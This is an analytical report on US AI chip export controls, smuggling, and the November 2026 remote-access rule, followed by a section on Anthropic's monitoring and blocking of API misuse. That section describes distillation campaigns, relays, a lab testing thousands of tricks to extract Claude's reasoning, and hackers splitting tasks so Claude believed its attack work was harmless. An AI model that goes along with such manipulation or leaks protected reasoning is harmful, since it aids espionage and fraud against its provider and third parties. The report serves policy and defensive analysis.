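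The gap is narrower in computing power than in dollars. If an H20 cost about $12,000, then $4.6 billion bought about 380,000 of them, or 57,000 H100 equivalents. Chips in the appliance-company order that Epoch AI counts as smuggled cost $50,000 each. At that price, $1 billion buys 20,000 chips, which would supply 20,000 H100 equivalents if they were all H100s and 44,000 if they were all Blackwells. On these rough figures, the licence requirement reduced the total flow of computing power, but by much less than the sales figures imply.

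In July 2025 Nvidia announced that it would get H20 licences after all, and in August it agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue. If losing the H20 had driven buyers to smugglers, its return should have drawn some of them back. But Chinese officials were by then questioning Nvidia about backdoors and discouraging companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 were about $50 million, roughly 1% of the earlier figure. We therefore can't tell from this episode whether legal supply reduces smuggling.

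### Licences without deliveries

In December 2025, President Trump cleared a much stronger chip, the H200, for sale to China, with a 25% fee for the US government. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that under a rule published in January 2026, BIS then began reviewing such licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The conditions include customer screening by the Chinese purchaser and independent testing of the chips in the United States, according to a BIS statement quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

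Representative Brian Mast used his powers as a committee chairman to release the licence records on 19 November 2026. The records cover December 2025 to May 2026. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, or about 26%, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

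The approved chips were H200s and AMD's roughly comparable MI325X. An H200 performs as many operations per second as an H100, so the approvals total about 880,000 H100e. That is more than the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China in total in 2024 and 2025.

Hardly any of these chips seem to have arrived. About ten companies had clearance by May 2026 but had received nothing, and in July a Commerce Department official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. The records mark some approved orders as "not shipped" (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). Nvidia said its licences came with strict conditions and limited volumes, and that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

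Nobody has publicly explained the gap between licences and deliveries. The fee and the conditions made the trade less attractive, and Beijing may have discouraged it, as it had with the H20. Policy loosened a lot in early 2026 as measured by licences, but very little as measured by deliveries.

The approvals still drew objections. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%. The Pentagon lists all four companies as allegedly backed by the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called their share "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had done any serious security review.

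The applications were also a source of intelligence. The committee says that some of Nvidia's requests used possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries. If so, the licensing process gave BIS the names of suspects before any chips shipped, much as the forged licence application exposed the alleged scheme in Taiwan. Few companies would have applied under a flat ban.

### Chinese-made chips

In remarks quoted by The Korea Times, Jensen Huang argued that restrictions strengthen Nvidia's Chinese competitors abroad by shielding them from American competition. He said open sales would keep Chinese customers dependent on American technology.

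The public evidence on how well Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's is thin, and some of it is old. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Each 910C has about three-quarters of the TPP of an H100. If Huawei met its target, it would produce about 450,000 H100e, roughly half of what BIS approved for sale in six months. TPP doesn't measure memory or software, where Nvidia's products are generally stronger.

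The choices of Chinese companies may be better evidence than the specifications. American suppliers applied to sell them 3.4 million chips in half a year, nearly three times the 1.2 million H100e that China had made or legally imported. That figure overstates demand, because a company that expects a partial refusal has good reason to ask for more than it needs. Even so, buyers who thought Huawei's chips were as good would have had little reason to seek so many American ones. Depue also found traces of Blackwell chips in six Chinese models, which suggests that developers use Nvidia's hardware when they can get it.

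The Chinese government seems willing to accept weaker chips for the sake of independence, since it discouraged companies from buying an American chip whose sale Washington was ready to allow. It is hard to say how much of this is a reaction to export controls. China was subsidising its chip industry long before the first AI chip controls in 2022, and the controls probably strengthened that policy.

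American rules still reach part of this substitute route. Many chip designers have no factories and depend on foundries to make their chips. A BIS rule of November 2026 made it harder for foundries and packaging companies to treat advanced chips from Chinese designers as exempt from control, according to the National Law Review (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns of immediate disruption for some designers of advanced chips in friendly countries such as Israel, which can't qualify for the rule's "authorized" status.

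### Renting instead of buying

The same November rule deals mainly with rented computing power, which Chinese companies had been using for years. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the wording did not expressly cover a data centre that kept the chips and sold only their computing power. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also published advice that providing computational capacity was not subject to its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

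Demand for chips then fell in China and rose in nearby countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. This is probably the clearest displacement on record, from a closed route to one that seemed legal. But other factors also drew data centres to the region. Singapore had paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022, which pushed builders across the strait to Johor in Malaysia, and Western cloud companies were expanding there too.

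The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a draft rule in January 2024 to carry out Executive Order 14110. It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, including those who came through foreign resellers, and to report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. BIS had not finalised the rule when the new president revoked the order in January 2025.

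That same month, the outgoing administration had issued a much broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and required licences for chip exports worldwide. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. No new rule replaced it for the next eighteen months.

Shenzhen University paid an intermediary 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, for access to Amazon's cloud, Reuters reported in August 2024. At $5.60 an hour for an H100, the price Sastry and colleagues use, that would buy 5,000 chip-hours, or about seven chips for a month. A check of only the name on the account might have found the intermediary but not the university, which is why the draft rule's treatment of resellers mattered.

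Johor is a far larger case. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of its data-centre capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. The figure doesn't show how much of that capacity holds American AI chips, or how much of the computing is used to train models. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said the large cloud companies in the country are mostly Western and use the capacity mainly for themselves, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. He was describing all of Malaysia, so his statement and the Johor figure could both be true.

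### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its remote access rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as preventing companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide if they know it will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to a company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a restricted country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, as well as Macau.

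The threshold covers linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading one customer's chips over three connected buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) defines linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

The rule also applies after chips are delivered. If a data centre bought its chips for a Malaysian bank and later rents them to a Chinese developer on this scale, the change needs authorisation, even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already providing this much computing to restricted companies have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

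A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Recipients headquartered in the United States don't need this licence, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports naming the parties, their parent companies, the destination, and the type and number of chips. Under this provision, BIS therefore controls shipments to most buyers in the five countries but monitors shipments to American companies.

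BIS could later inspect random samples from both groups to see whether more chips went missing under reporting or under licensing. The comparison would be imperfect because the groups would differ in other ways. For example, a large American cloud company has more to lose from a smuggling scandal than a new Singaporean one does.

### What 12 million TPP can do

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The limit of 12 million TPP therefore equals about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports a similar figure of about 750, citing TechCrunch. If a Blackwell supplies 2.2 H100e, about 345 Blackwells would reach the limit.

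A customer can rent that much for as long as it likes, because the threshold is based on the speed of the chips, not how long they are rented. The table shows how long 758 H100s would take to complete training runs of different sizes, at the 30% utilisation that Sastry and colleagues assume.

| Training run | Operations | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | under 10^23 | under 5 days |
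| Job that Seferis and Fist would flag | 10^24 | 51 days |
| EU threshold | 10^25 | 17 months |
| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10^25 | 2.8 years |
| US reporting threshold of 2023 | 10^26 | 14 years |

A Chinese developer that stays under the limit can't train a frontier model at one site in a useful time, but it could still train a specialised model, fine-tune a large open one or serve a finished model to many customers. The limit is also far too high to affect a small group seeking help with a cyberattack, and the rule wasn't written for that purpose.

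The licence requirement is considerably stricter than the standard data centres had recently been following. Earlier in November, Nvidia told operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could therefore have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese customers. A single Chinese company can now have about 757 before the licence requirement applies.

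### A licence that depends on knowing the customer

To apply the rule correctly, someone has to establish several facts about each large rental:

1. where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters
2. whether the customer trains or provides models for a company in a restricted country
3. how much computing that company receives across all linked sites
4. whether an exemption applies
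5. whether any of this has changed since the chips arrived

Nvidia's sales records may name only a server maker, which isn't enough to settle any of these questions. The rule therefore relies on know-your-customer (KYC) checks along the whole chain. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's requirement for "robust due diligence" on customers' direct and indirect ownership.

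A rule that punishes only knowing violations can reward a seller for not asking who the user is. To prevent this, BIS requires suppliers to obtain and keep records of a data centre's own customer checks. Katten warns that if the data centre can't or won't provide them, BIS will presume the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the problem before shipping.

Malaysia's trade ministry doesn't yet have details from data centre operators about their customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said operators had never had to disclose this and that most have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Colocation operators, which provide the building, power and cooling while tenants bring their own servers, may not know who ultimately uses the machines.

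The exemption for recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show people, lets a Chinese shopping site rent more than 12 million TPP to recommend goods, but the site can't use the same chips to generate text or images. An ownership record won't show whether it does, so the operator would have to examine the workload or trust the customer. Companies also can't be sure how long the exemption lasts because, according to Katten, the rule's introduction appears to allow it for only 90 days before requiring a licence.

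Licensing and KYC are therefore not really alternatives here. If BIS had finalised its 2024 proposal, American cloud providers might now have almost three years of customer records. Foreign operators would still have no such records, because the proposal covered American companies and their resellers.

### What the rule leaves out

The simplest gap in the rule is that it doesn't cover rentals below the threshold. Shenzhen University's rental of seven chips for a month is one of the best-known cases of the practice, but the rule would not have stopped it because it was only about a hundredth of the limit.

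A company can also combine several rentals below the threshold. If it hired 700 H100s from each of five unconnected providers, it would have 3,500, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about three years. The sites might count as linked if the company used them all for one training run, but detecting the shared workload would require the pooled records that Seferis and Fist propose.

Hidden ownership is harder to detect. The licence requirement depends on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, so a Chinese developer could try to avoid it by setting up a new company in Singapore with local directors and no declared parent. This would be illegal, because the due-diligence duty covers indirect ownership and control, and the rule also applies when a foreign customer is serving a Chinese company. But proving it could take years, as the Megaspeed investigation suggests.

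American data centres also seem to fall largely outside the rule. The licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a chip installed in Virginia has not left the United States. The abandoned KYC proposal would have covered American providers directly.

Data centres can also buy chips that aren't subject to American controls. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export rules, because Huawei probably made them with American technology, but the US can hardly enforce those rules against a Chinese company in China. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their AI processors, but only those subject to US export controls. A Johor operator that replaced Nvidia's chips with uncontrolled ones would not have to disclose the new chips, so the Malaysian authorities would know less about it than before.

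### Doubts about BIS's authority

The rule may be open to challenge in court. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to remote access. WilmerHale says this support suggests the agency thought it needed a new law. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told Congress that existing controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access. The House has passed the bill, but it will lapse if the Senate doesn't act before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

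BIS now also says that the October 2023 rule already prohibited many of these rentals. According to Katten, the agency says existing controls cover capacity if a restricted company buys it or is its only or main user. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". *BIS Buys a New Toaster* is sarcastic about them, since many companies had understood the rentals to be legal.

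The dispute affects how much operators will reveal. BIS encourages them to report past violations voluntarily, but an operator that reports one would be admitting to something it may never have considered illegal. Some will probably prefer to end the rental quietly, which would reduce Chinese access without giving BIS any record of it.

BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Treasury and Commerce had been arguing publicly over Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have delayed restrictions on it to protect relations with China. BIS, which must enforce the rule, may therefore not have wanted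 it.

### The first weeks

By early December 2026, no public evidence showed that the rule had reduced the computing power available to Chinese companies. The early evidence is about investors' mood. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, interviewed people in Malaysia's data-centre business a week after the rule took effect. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, said that investors had not pulled their money out of Johor but had become more selective, and that projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding.

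A former project manager based in Shanghai went further, saying that up to half of the future capacity signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen". He also said that operators had reserved far more electricity than they needed, to lock in the price, and had set aside half of it for expected Chinese clients. Some of those projects might therefore have failed even without the rule.

Other forecasts are milder. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the restrictions could lower Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points at worst, if disruption lasted six months and a quarter of current construction were postponed. Royce Tan expects some delays but no fundamental change in demand. Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, about 35% of all approved investment, so it has a strong interest in keeping the industry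 growing.

Malaysia has a strong interest in satisfying Washington, which has threatened import restrictions and further licensing rules for countries that tolerate evasion. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators to comply and said the government would notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington clarified the requirements, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. He added that Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips illegally and would need shipping documents before accusing anyone. A Malaysian bill requiring data centres to disclose their chips is not due to reach parliament until 2027.

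China's foreign ministry immediately accused Washington of economic coercion and of interfering in China's trade with other countries, and said Beijing would protect its interests. It did not announce any specific measures, but the H20 episode suggests that Beijing could, for example, steer companies towards Chinese chips.

Several other events make the rule's effect hard to isolate. Nvidia had given operators its 51% instruction only days earlier. On 24 November the US government put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist, and Malaysia told data centres not to serve them. At the end of the month Nvidia announced its compulsory tracking of chips at foreign neoclouds. If Chinese rentals in Johor fall in 2027, any of these could be the cause, as could a chip shortage or a shift to data centres inside China.

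The February deadline should provide the first useful count, because operators that want to keep large Chinese customers will have to name them in their licence applications. BIS could compare those names with its export records and the chips that Nvidia's tool locates in the region. If only a few operators apply, BIS will have to find out whether the others lost their Chinese customers, cut each one to fewer than 758 chips, or kept serving large ones without applying.

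## Company records of monitoring and blocking at model APIs

A company that runs a model API can both monitor and block customers through it, and can change its rules quickly. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, tightened its rules during 2026 and published figures from before and after the change. These figures, most of which concern distillation, are the closest available thing to a comparison of monitoring and blocking.

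The comparison is imperfect because the companies doing the distilling were never supposed to be customers. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. In September 2025 it also barred companies worldwide that Chinese entities own or control, and expected to lose revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. Anthropic therefore used monitoring to enforce a ban, looking for customers who had lied about who they were and closing their accounts. In 2026 it began to limit what customers could extract from the model.

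### Closing accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes campaigns by the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. By Anthropic's count, the campaigns generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce. Only comparison across accounts revealed the pattern of near-identical prompts sent tens of thousands of times, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic says it traced some of the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

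Anthropic found it easier to identify the laboratories than to keep them out. When it closed an account, another took its place, and a single network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic says it followed the campaign through to the launch of MiniMax's model, so early detection let it observe the copying but did not prevent the release.

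Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports much larger counts. It attributes new campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories and gives totals for five of them. The daily averages below are those totals divided by the number of days in each period.

| Laboratory | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count | Daily average |
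|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no total | – | – |
| SenseTime | – | no total | – | – |

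The September totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February figure. Closing accounts evidently didn't end the campaigns, but we can't tell how much they grew, because Anthropic also got better at finding them.

The figures for Alibaba show how large that uncertainty is. Anthropic first accused the company in mid-2026 of generating 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The later total of 151 million covers May to July, so the two figures overlap and can't be added together. Even if the later total includes all 28.8 million, it contains another 122 million. If those all came after 5 June, Alibaba's daily traffic more than tripled, from about 640,000 exchanges to 2.2 million. If they didn't, Anthropic missed a large part of the campaign in its first account. Estimates of chip smuggling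 are uncertain in the same way.

Anthropic reports that Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account, which is a lot for one person. Moonshot's traffic was much harder to distinguish from ordinary use. In one ten-day period it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. A usage cap low enough to block that traffic would also block nearly every paying customer.

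Those 300,000 requests came from Moonshot's own customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded them to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if its own Kimi model had written them, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. One customer, probably connected to the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of surveillance footage of a single person. DeepSeek also forwarded some customers' requests, and one of them exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. Chip registers and cloud billing records couldn't have revealed any of this. Moonshot's customers were also sending private material to an American company without knowing it, which should worry anybody who wants API providers to keep and study more of their traffic.

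### Resellers

Most of the laboratories reached Claude through relay services, also called transfer stations. A relay pools many accounts and sells access to them, so the provider sees the relay but not the person using it. Some relays operate openly. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a Beijing office building where about six tenants sell access to American models. Resellers like these advertise on public websites, take payment in yuan and forward requests through accounts registered abroad.

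The security company Team Cymru tried to count the relays from outside. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports that the company's researchers confirmed 10,867 relays from eight days of scanning data, and that the number later grew to more than 80,000. The article doesn't say whether new relays had opened or the researchers had found more that were already running. The smaller figure is better documented, because the article's breakdown by software covers only the first 10,867 relays.

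Almost all of those 10,867 relays ran one of two free programs by the same developer. That developer is probably not an effective chokepoint, because other people have already copied the newer program's code more than 8,000 times. The relays were spread over 457 hosting networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them.

A relay count also doesn't measure distillation, because many customers probably only want to use a model they can't buy in their own country. Team Cymru found 17 relays that sent traffic straight to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading 1.4. Markovic notes that this imbalance could fit large-scale automated querying, but the researchers couldn't read the requests. Ordinary coding tools can produce a similar imbalance because they resend the earlier conversation with every request.

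Laboratories can also use resellers to avoid direct contact with the API. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a relay through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax. The shell company offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. When a laboratory buys transcripts, Anthropic might identify every account that produced them and still find only the vendor's customers. Identity checks, which Anthropic can demand when it suspects resale, work better against someone using many false names than against a vendor who records real people's conversations.

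### The government's advisory

In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI jointly issued an advisory on the copying of American models, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They name five of the laboratories that Anthropic accused (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu) and add StepFun. They say the six companies have extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

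The advisory gives Anthropic's accusations some outside support, though perhaps not independent support, since Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities. The agencies go further than Anthropic in calling distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. But the dates in their account of DeepSeek don't fit. They say DeepSeek distilled American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and R1 had come out that January. The agencies may have combined evidence about several generations of DeepSeek's models.

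NSA, CISA and FBI say the Chinese companies spread their traffic over several providers and switch automatically when one blocks them. The agencies therefore recommend that model developers, cloud companies and resellers of model access pool their records. They also want developers to detect suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers that suspected distillers receive. The altered answers would spoil a distiller's training data without alerting it, but an honest customer wrongly suspected of distilling would also get worse answers without being told.

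Anthropic's February and September accounts of the campaigns contain no replies from the accused companies. Zhipu did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's claims in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, but that isn't an admission. Fortune (2026) presented the February claims as allegations in a debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins, and Anthropic accepts that distillation is a common and legitimate training method. The false identities and stolen payment cards it alleges would be fraud in any case, but Anthropic holds the account records that tie them to particular companies, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

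### Restricting the model's reasoning

Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers, and distillers value that reasoning more than the answer because a smaller model can learn from it how to work through a problem. Anthropic encrypts the full reasoning before returning it to the customer. The customer's software sends the encrypted text back with the next request so Claude can continue where it left off. Several laboratories still found ways to make Claude reveal its reasoning.

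Anthropic introduced several restrictions in the autumn of 2026. One, described in its *Preserved thinking*, makes the API check that encrypted reasoning comes back with exactly the conversation that produced it. If the customer has changed the conversation, the API returns an error, or drops the reasoning if the customer has chosen that option. Anthropic first applied the check to accounts created from 31 August, where it saw the most abuse. The check covers every account on two newer models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On some models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it. This makes account bans more effective, because a distiller can no longer easily move its encrypted transcripts to a new account.

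Anthropic also added a two-stage classifier, a program that blocks requests that seem designed to extract reasoning. The company imposed tighter usage limits on people who keep trying. Since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests, according to CNN Chile.

An experiment by one of the laboratories shows why Anthropic might want to charge for failed requests. The laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory later used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Even a filter that stops 99.9% of tricks would let 12 out of 12,000 through, and the laboratory needs only one. Charging for failed requests makes the search for a working trick more expensive, except for someone who pays with a stolen card.

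Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports "early evidence" that the new methods reduced the data harvested by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times quotes the same result, with the number of extracted reasoning tokens "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". According to CNN Chile, the amount was too small to measure on some days, and Anthropic sometimes banned accounts within two hours.

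This is a much better result than Anthropic reported from closing accounts, but the figure covers less than the headlines suggest. It includes only reasoning tokens, and a laboratory can still train on Claude's final answers. It also includes only the extraction that Anthropic recognises, so it would fall if some distillers learned to disguise their requests, even though they were still collecting data. Anthropic introduced the restrictions within a few weeks of one another, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

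The remaining exchanges could still be useful to a distiller. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had shrunk in the same proportion, between 1.5 million and 15 million would be left. The higher number is close to the total for all three laboratories in February, and even the lower one is ten times what Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek then. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. But a distiller who needs the full amount, and could once have collected it in three months, would need two and a half years at a tenth of the speed and 25 years at a hundredth. By then the copied model would be obsolete.

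CNN Chile reports that Anthropic also admits it hasn't yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new defences, and that it expects to keep adapting them to new evasion attempts indefinitely. The 90 to 99% figure therefore describes the first weeks, before the most capable laboratories had made a serious effort to adapt.

The stated false-positive rate is below 0.1%, but it applies to a huge number of requests. If honest customers sent a billion requests a day (an invented number), the filter could wrongly block up to a million of them. Developers who edit earlier parts of a conversation for legitimate reasons, such as to shorten it, also had to change their software. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that an innocent customer may find it hard to accept paying for a blocked request.

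KultureGeek also notes that these are Anthropic's own measurements, not an independent audit. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and benefits from the publicity of a large reduction. In February it used its findings to argue for export controls, which it has long supported, saying that Chinese laboratories' progress depended in significant part on copying American models. It also disclosed less flattering information, including the admission about untested defences and how easily Alibaba replaced its accounts. An auditor could check the central claim by sending many disguised extraction requests to Anthropic's API and counting how many succeeded.

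Anthropic says it turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Undetected distillers are therefore lucrative customers, so a provider that is short of money has a reason not to look closely for them.

### Where blocked users went

The best evidence that blocking one model moves users to others comes from Zhipu. While developing its GLM-5.3 model, the company tried to copy the cyber capabilities of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Anthropic says that Fable's safeguards made the attempt less effective until Zhipu gave up on Fable. Zhipu's employees then switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and to another American company's leading model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. They took most of the answers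 from the other company's model and used Claude mainly to grade them.

Evidence of displacement in the chip trade rests mostly on timing. For example, smuggling seemed to rise after the H20 restriction. Here Anthropic also reports the motive. But Anthropic has an interest in saying that a rival's safeguards are weaker, and because it doesn't name the rival, nobody else can confirm its account. If the account is accurate, the block protected Fable but didn't keep the capability from Zhipu. A US government centre rated Zhipu's finished model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

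In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. The platform automatically sent a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform's users also kept reaching Claude through partner services that retain no data, which protects customers' privacy but leaves the provider much less to monitor.

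In another case, a researcher outside the United States spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, exchanging thousands of messages with Claude. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among the weakest models the company offers. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

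In the earlier cost model, a worse substitute reduces what the actor gains even if they don't give up. The bird flu researcher fits this, but Anthropic itself estimated how little the weaker models helped. Zhipu lost less, because another company's best model was available. How much one company's block achieves depends on the best model that others leave less well protected.

Substitutes are even easier to find for customers who obey a ban. Tom's Hardware reported that within hours of the news of Anthropic's September 2025 ban, Zhipu released tools to help Claude users move to its own model and offered 20 million free tokens. This shows how quickly a competitor can respond, but not how many customers accepted the offer.

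### Catching attackers in time

Someone distilling a model has to collect data for weeks or months, which gives the provider time to notice, but someone using a model to break into computers may need only hours.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025) reports that the hackers divided the work into small tasks and persuaded the model that it wasn't doing anything harmful. Claude then carried out much of the attack itself, at times making several requests a second.

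Anthropic began to suspect the operation in September. Over the next ten days, it investigated the operation's extent, banned accounts as it found them, and notified the affected organisations. By then a few intrusions had succeeded, and the hackers had stolen passwords and private data. Monitoring probably limited the damage and gave the victims a warning they might not otherwise have had, but it didn't prevent the first thefts.

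The cases from 2026 leave even less time to block an account. Anthropic describes criminals who went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. If Anthropic had closed their account within two hours, its best reported speed against distillers, they would still have had about two-thirds of the time they needed. In a related case, an attacker used an AI customer's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An identity check on that account would have identified the legitimate company that owned it, rather than the attacker.

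Some misuse is also hard to recognise from any single request. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who talked with at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Claude's instructions looked like those for ordinary role-play, and the deception wasn't visible in any one conversation. Another customer used Claude to buy goods for Russian military suppliers in breach of European trade controls, through requests for price quotes and supplier lists that each looked mundane. Anthropic found both only by looking at many requests together. Its public cases include only the misuse it caught, and nobody knows what share of all misuse that is, so there is no detection rate for APIs either.

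The method from the November case has since spread. Anthropic says every type of attacker it investigated in 2026, from state agencies to individuals, uses AI in a similar way, and that anyone can download software that does much of the organising. An attacker who loses a Claude account can connect the same software to another model.

### Holding back the strongest functions

If monitoring is too slow to stop an intruder, a provider can keep the most dangerous functions from the public in advance. Anthropic, for example, makes Fable generally available with safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to do harmful cyber work, and doesn't offer its Mythos models to the general public.

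In the cyber cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. It also saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. Restricted access could explain these results, but there are other explanations. Fable came out partway through the period, so attackers had less time to use it. Opus was also good enough for many attackers, so they had little reason to struggle with a better-protected model. Restricting the best model works partly because slightly weaker ones are easier to use, and we don't know what attackers would do if every provider tightened its safeguards at once.

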